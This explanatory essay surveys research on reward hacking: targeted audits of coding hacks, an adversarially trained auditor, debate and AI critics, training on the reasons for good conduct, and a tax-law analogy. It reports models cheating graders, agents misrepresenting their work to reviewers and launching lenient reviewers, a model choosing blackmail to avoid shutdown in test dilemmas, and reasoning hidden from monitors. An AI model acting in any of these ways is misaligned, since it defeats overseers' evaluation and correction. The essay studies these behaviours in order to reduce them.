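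If an audit catches all four hacks and cancels their rewards, all 16 programs have a reward of 0. None is above or below average, so the model learns nothing from the group. If each hack instead gets −1, the average falls to −0.25. Each hack is then 0.75 below average and each failure 0.25 above, so training pushes the model away from hacks as strongly as it would have pushed it towards them without the audit.

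### Choosing which outputs to audit

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, also worked out which groups to audit. A hack gains most when few other programs in its group pass. If it is the only one of 16 to pass, its score is 0.94 above the group average, but if twelve pass, its score is only 0.25 above. Li and colleagues therefore audit the groups with the fewest passes first. These groups also take little work to audit, because only the passing programs need a second check.

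They tried this in two environments where models were already known to hack. In one, a 4-billion-parameter model solved programming problems from LeetCode, and a flaw in the grader let a program supply its own tests. In the other, called Countdown-Code, a 3-billion-parameter model had to reach a target number by arithmetic and could cheat by changing the target. At the start, about a quarter of each model's outputs were hacks, and both models then trained for another 40 steps. The penalty for a caught hack was equivalent to −1 in the example above.

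| Programs audited on LeetCode problems | Share of passes audited | Hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 53% |
| Random programs | 33% | 46–56% |
| Random groups | 33% | 36–52% |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 33% | close to 0% |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 20% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 10% | 40–45% |

The failure of random audits fits the calculation, since a hack still earns 1 − 2/3 = 0.33 on average when developers audit a third of passes. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes worked even at rates well below the break-even rate of one half, because it caught the hacks that training would have strengthened most. It also took about half as many audits as the random methods, since fewer programs passed the initial tests once hacking stopped. Results on Countdown-Code were similar. With 28 percent of passes audited,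 hacks made up 50 percent of outputs at the end of training under random group audits and 0.1 percent under targeted ones, though Li and colleagues ran the random version only once.

The size of the penalty mattered as much as the choice of groups to audit. On the LeetCode problems, auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step almost eliminated hacking when the penalty was equivalent to −1. When the audits only cancelled the reward, 46 percent of outputs were still hacks.

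Becker's inequality suggests that developers could audit less often if they raised the penalty further. When Li and colleagues audited 10 percent of passes with a penalty equivalent to −4, hacking fell to 2 percent but then rose again, reaching 45 percent when they continued the run. For random audits, the break-even rate with that penalty would be 20 percent. In Countdown-Code, they stopped the hacking by auditing 28 percent of answers at random with a penalty equivalent to about −6, but the model's solve rate on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than under targeted audits. Li and colleagues think the extra randomness in training caused this drop, because auditing every pass with the smaller penalty barely reduced accuracy.

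Li and colleagues could often predict before a run whether an audit plan would push the starting model towards hacks or away from them. Their calculations matched the result in 33 of 39 runs. Unlike Kleiman's dynamic concentration, the method doesn't require the model to have information about whom the auditor will check first.

Auditing the groups with the fewest passing programs works better if the audits start early. In LeetCode runs where audits only cancelled rewards, hacking spread until more than 80 percent of hacks were in groups where at least 12 of the 16 programs passed. By then, the groups with the fewest passes contained no more hacks than randomly chosen groups.

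The largest limitation is that both environments had an accurate audit that was easy to run. Li and colleagues could have run it on every output, and they limited its use only for the experiment. If the accurate check is an expert reading for an hour, auditing 20 percent of passes may be impractical, and 10 percent wasn't enough on the LeetCode problems. If the audit were flawed, training would also push the model towards whatever it missed.

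### A cheap auditor for every output

Developers can instead train an auditor that uses little enough compute to check every answer. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to exploit a reward model without being detected, and simultaneously trained a small auditor to recognise the first model's exploits from activity inside the reward model. They then used the auditor in ordinary training, where it reduced the reward for any answer it flagged as a likely exploit.

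After reinforcement learning on coding tasks, Llama-3.1-8B cheated 18.4 percent of the time with the auditor, compared with 56.9 percent without it. The model also solved slightly more problems with the auditor, 38.4 percent instead of 37.1. But it had cheated only 3.8 percent of the time before reinforcement learning, so the auditor slowed the growth of cheating without stopping it.

One possible reason is that a penalized cheat can still earn more than a failure. If the auditor multiplies a reward of 1 by 0.3, the cheat still earns 0.3. The auditor also stayed the same while the main model trained, so the model could in principle have learned what the auditor missed. Beigi and colleagues expect this to be a small problem because the auditor had already learned from a model trying to evade it.

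### Debate and AI critics

An evaluator has an advantage when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a couple of minutes, however long it took to solve. But reviewing a long program can take longer than writing it. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, raters misjudged 46 percent of the trained model's programs.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to make answers easier to check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. The hope is that when one system makes a mistake, the other can show the judge exactly where it is.

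Suppose one debater lies about the sum of 1,024 numbers. The judge doesn't have time to add them up, but can ask the liar for the sums of the first half and the second half. These have to add up to the false total, so at least one of them is false too. The opponent points to a false one, and the liar has to split that half in the same way. After ten rounds the two sides disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up.

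According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Irving and colleagues proved that, in theory, a judge with limited computing time can settle any question in the class PSPACE by judging a debate in which both sides argue as well as possible. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with limited memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

Real debaters may not know where the mistake is. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of them false, and neither side can find the false step without checking them all. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to say why. A judge who has time to check only ten steps, chosen at random, will find the false step 1 percent of the time.

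*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes this, the obfuscated arguments problem, as a major obstacle for earlier work on debate. A newer form of debate, from 2025, avoids the problem for questions that break down into sufficiently stable parts, roughly meaning that small errors in judging the parts don't change the overall answer. An argument that fails if any one of its 1,000 steps is false doesn't qualify.

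In practice, much of the benefit of debate may come from having a critic. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a strong model answered a question and defended its answer. The same model, acting as a critic, then said whether the answer was right, and a weaker model judged the answer. The table shows the gain in the judge's accuracy compared with hearing only the defence, in percentage points, on a measure that weights correct and incorrect answers equally.

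| Task | Strong model | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | 15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 |

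The last two differences could be chance. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain them, because it was larger for the last pair than for the first. In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Neither was true of the other two pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more, and five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

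When the critic helped, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected hardly any more of the right ones. Reducing wrong acceptances helps training more than reducing wrong rejections, because rewarding a wrong answer trains the model to repeat it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so developers could get most of the benefit from one critique.

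Debate can help people too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known technologies. Participants chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. About half started with a false belief about the topic in general.

Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, only a little better than the 50 percent they would get by guessing. Hearing from a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two statements didn't help. A weighted vote among several people reached 65.3 percent. Results for the AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, which may have been chance.

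Neither of these experiments trained the debaters, so they don't show how well debate works when a model learns from the judge's decisions. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 experiment in which training by debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback, and another in which debaters learned to exploit the judge.

AI agents can also fool AI reviewers outside formal debates. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents whose write-ups convinced reviewers that they had done work they hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewer had been told to look for such cheating. Some agents also launched their own reviewers with instructions that made the reviews less critical. Developers who use AI reviewers should therefore choose the reviewers themselves and have them inspect the work rather than a description of it.

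### Training on reasons

A model that cared about the purpose of its task would pass up some exploits even if the evaluator couldn't detect them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's attempts to train this kind of motivation. In the paper's fictional dilemmas, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22 percent of the time.

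Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations like those in the tests lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text modelled on the tests. The resulting model also did better on a separate assessment of misbehaviour.

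These comparisons don't prove that the reasons made the difference. To get examples with more ethical reasoning, the researchers gave extra instructions to the model that wrote them, such as to be honest and to defer to people. Those instructions may have improved the examples in other ways too. The conversations also depended heavily on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved 19 percent of the time.

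Kutasov and colleagues also trained on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that later stage was itself meant to make the model harmless. They don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in training that encouraged it.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a harder test. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well and another on documents about AIs that choose badly. A third copy got neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

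The copies scored in the expected order on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but their average scores were about the same on tests of agents, including impossible coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. The copies trained on good and on bad examples behaved similarly in conversation, and both did at least as well as the third copy. The researchers suggest that reading about misbehaviour of any kind may help a model learn good behaviour later.

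The two results are compatible, because the documents were different and Anthropic's later training favoured good behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers. But OpenAI's result suggests that a small amount of training on documents about good conduct won't keep a model behaving well through a lot of later training on something else.

Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher who studies what happens inside models, also cautions in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* found the same problem with training examples modelled on the tests. These examples improved test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Training that looked less like the tests worked better, but it covers only some new situations.

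### Judging by purpose in law

In tax law, a general anti-avoidance rule lets a tax authority or court cancel the benefit of a scheme that follows the wording of the law but defeats its purpose. American courts did much the same before any statute required it. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a taxpayer had created a company, used it to move some shares to herself at a lower rate of tax, and dissolved it within days. Her steps matched the law's definition of a corporate reorganisation, but the Supreme Court held that Congress had not meant the definition to cover a transaction with no business purpose.

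In 2010 Congress wrote a version of this approach into the tax code. Where the rule applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving tax.

Rules like these make a tax scheme illegal if it defeats the tax code's purpose, even if it follows the wording. People who use such a scheme can then succeed only by exploiting the limits of the tax authority, which might miss the scheme or misjudge it. Without such a rule, the scheme would be lawful however well the authority understood it. With the rule, the authority no longer has to foresee every scheme, but it has to investigate more transactions and decide what each is for.

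Taxpayers also lose some predictability. A company planning a merger can't be sure a court will accept its business reasons, so some companies will give up deals that a court would have allowed. Tax authorities can help by ruling on transactions in advance, but this takes more of their time. Britain's general anti-abuse rule, from 2013, limits the problem by covering only arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. This protects ordinary tax planning but leaves milder avoidance to other rules.

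AI developers face a similar tradeoff when they tell an evaluator to judge by purpose. The evaluator can then reject an exploit that no written criterion mentions, but judges can disagree more about how to apply a vague instruction, as He and colleagues found with the principles in Constitutional AI.

A model that follows the purpose of an instruction rather than its wording can also be unpredictable, like the lift operator that made opposite decisions under the same law. A user who gives an exact instruction may prefer that the model follow it or ask a question instead of guessing its purpose.

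Anti-avoidance rules let an enforcer punish a tax scheme whether or not the people behind it share the legislature's aims. Training on reasons, by contrast, is meant to change what the model aims for, which would help even when nobody is checking.

### Whether better motives can replace better evaluation

At any one moment, better motives and better evaluation can partly substitute for each other. Suppose a model attempts an exploit in 10 percent of its outputs and the evaluator misses 40 percent of these attempts. Training then rewards an exploit in 4 percent of outputs. Halving either rate lowers this to 2 percent, and halving both lowers it to 1 percent. Training would reward no exploits if the evaluator caught every attempt or if the model never made one.

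But models attempt exploits more often as training continues if exploits keep earning rewards. With no audits, the share of hacks on the LeetCode problems rose from 24 to 53 percent in 40 steps. A poor evaluator can therefore undo earlier training's effect on motives, so developers who want to keep that effect have more reason to improve evaluation.

A model with better motives can also help its evaluator. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat, giving developers information they would otherwise have to pay an auditor to find. If a model rarely hacks to begin with, targeted audits are also more likely to work before hacks become common. An AI critic with good motives should be less likely to overlook another model's cheating, though good motives won't help it find a flaw it can't understand.

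Developers also need evaluation to find out whether training on motives has worked. A model that behaves well only in tests would look the same as one that behaves well everywhere if both could tell they were being tested. Reading a model's written reasoning may help less in future. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. The interpretability team is therefore working on ways to monitor models' internal activity directly.

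None of these studies varied motives and evaluation together. Researchers could teach one copy of a model the reasons for honest work, then train it and an untaught copy under audits of 0, 10, 20 and 30 percent of passes. If the taught copy stayed honest with fewer audits, training on motives would reduce the evaluation needed. If both copies needed the same number of audits, that training would at most have delayed the hacking.
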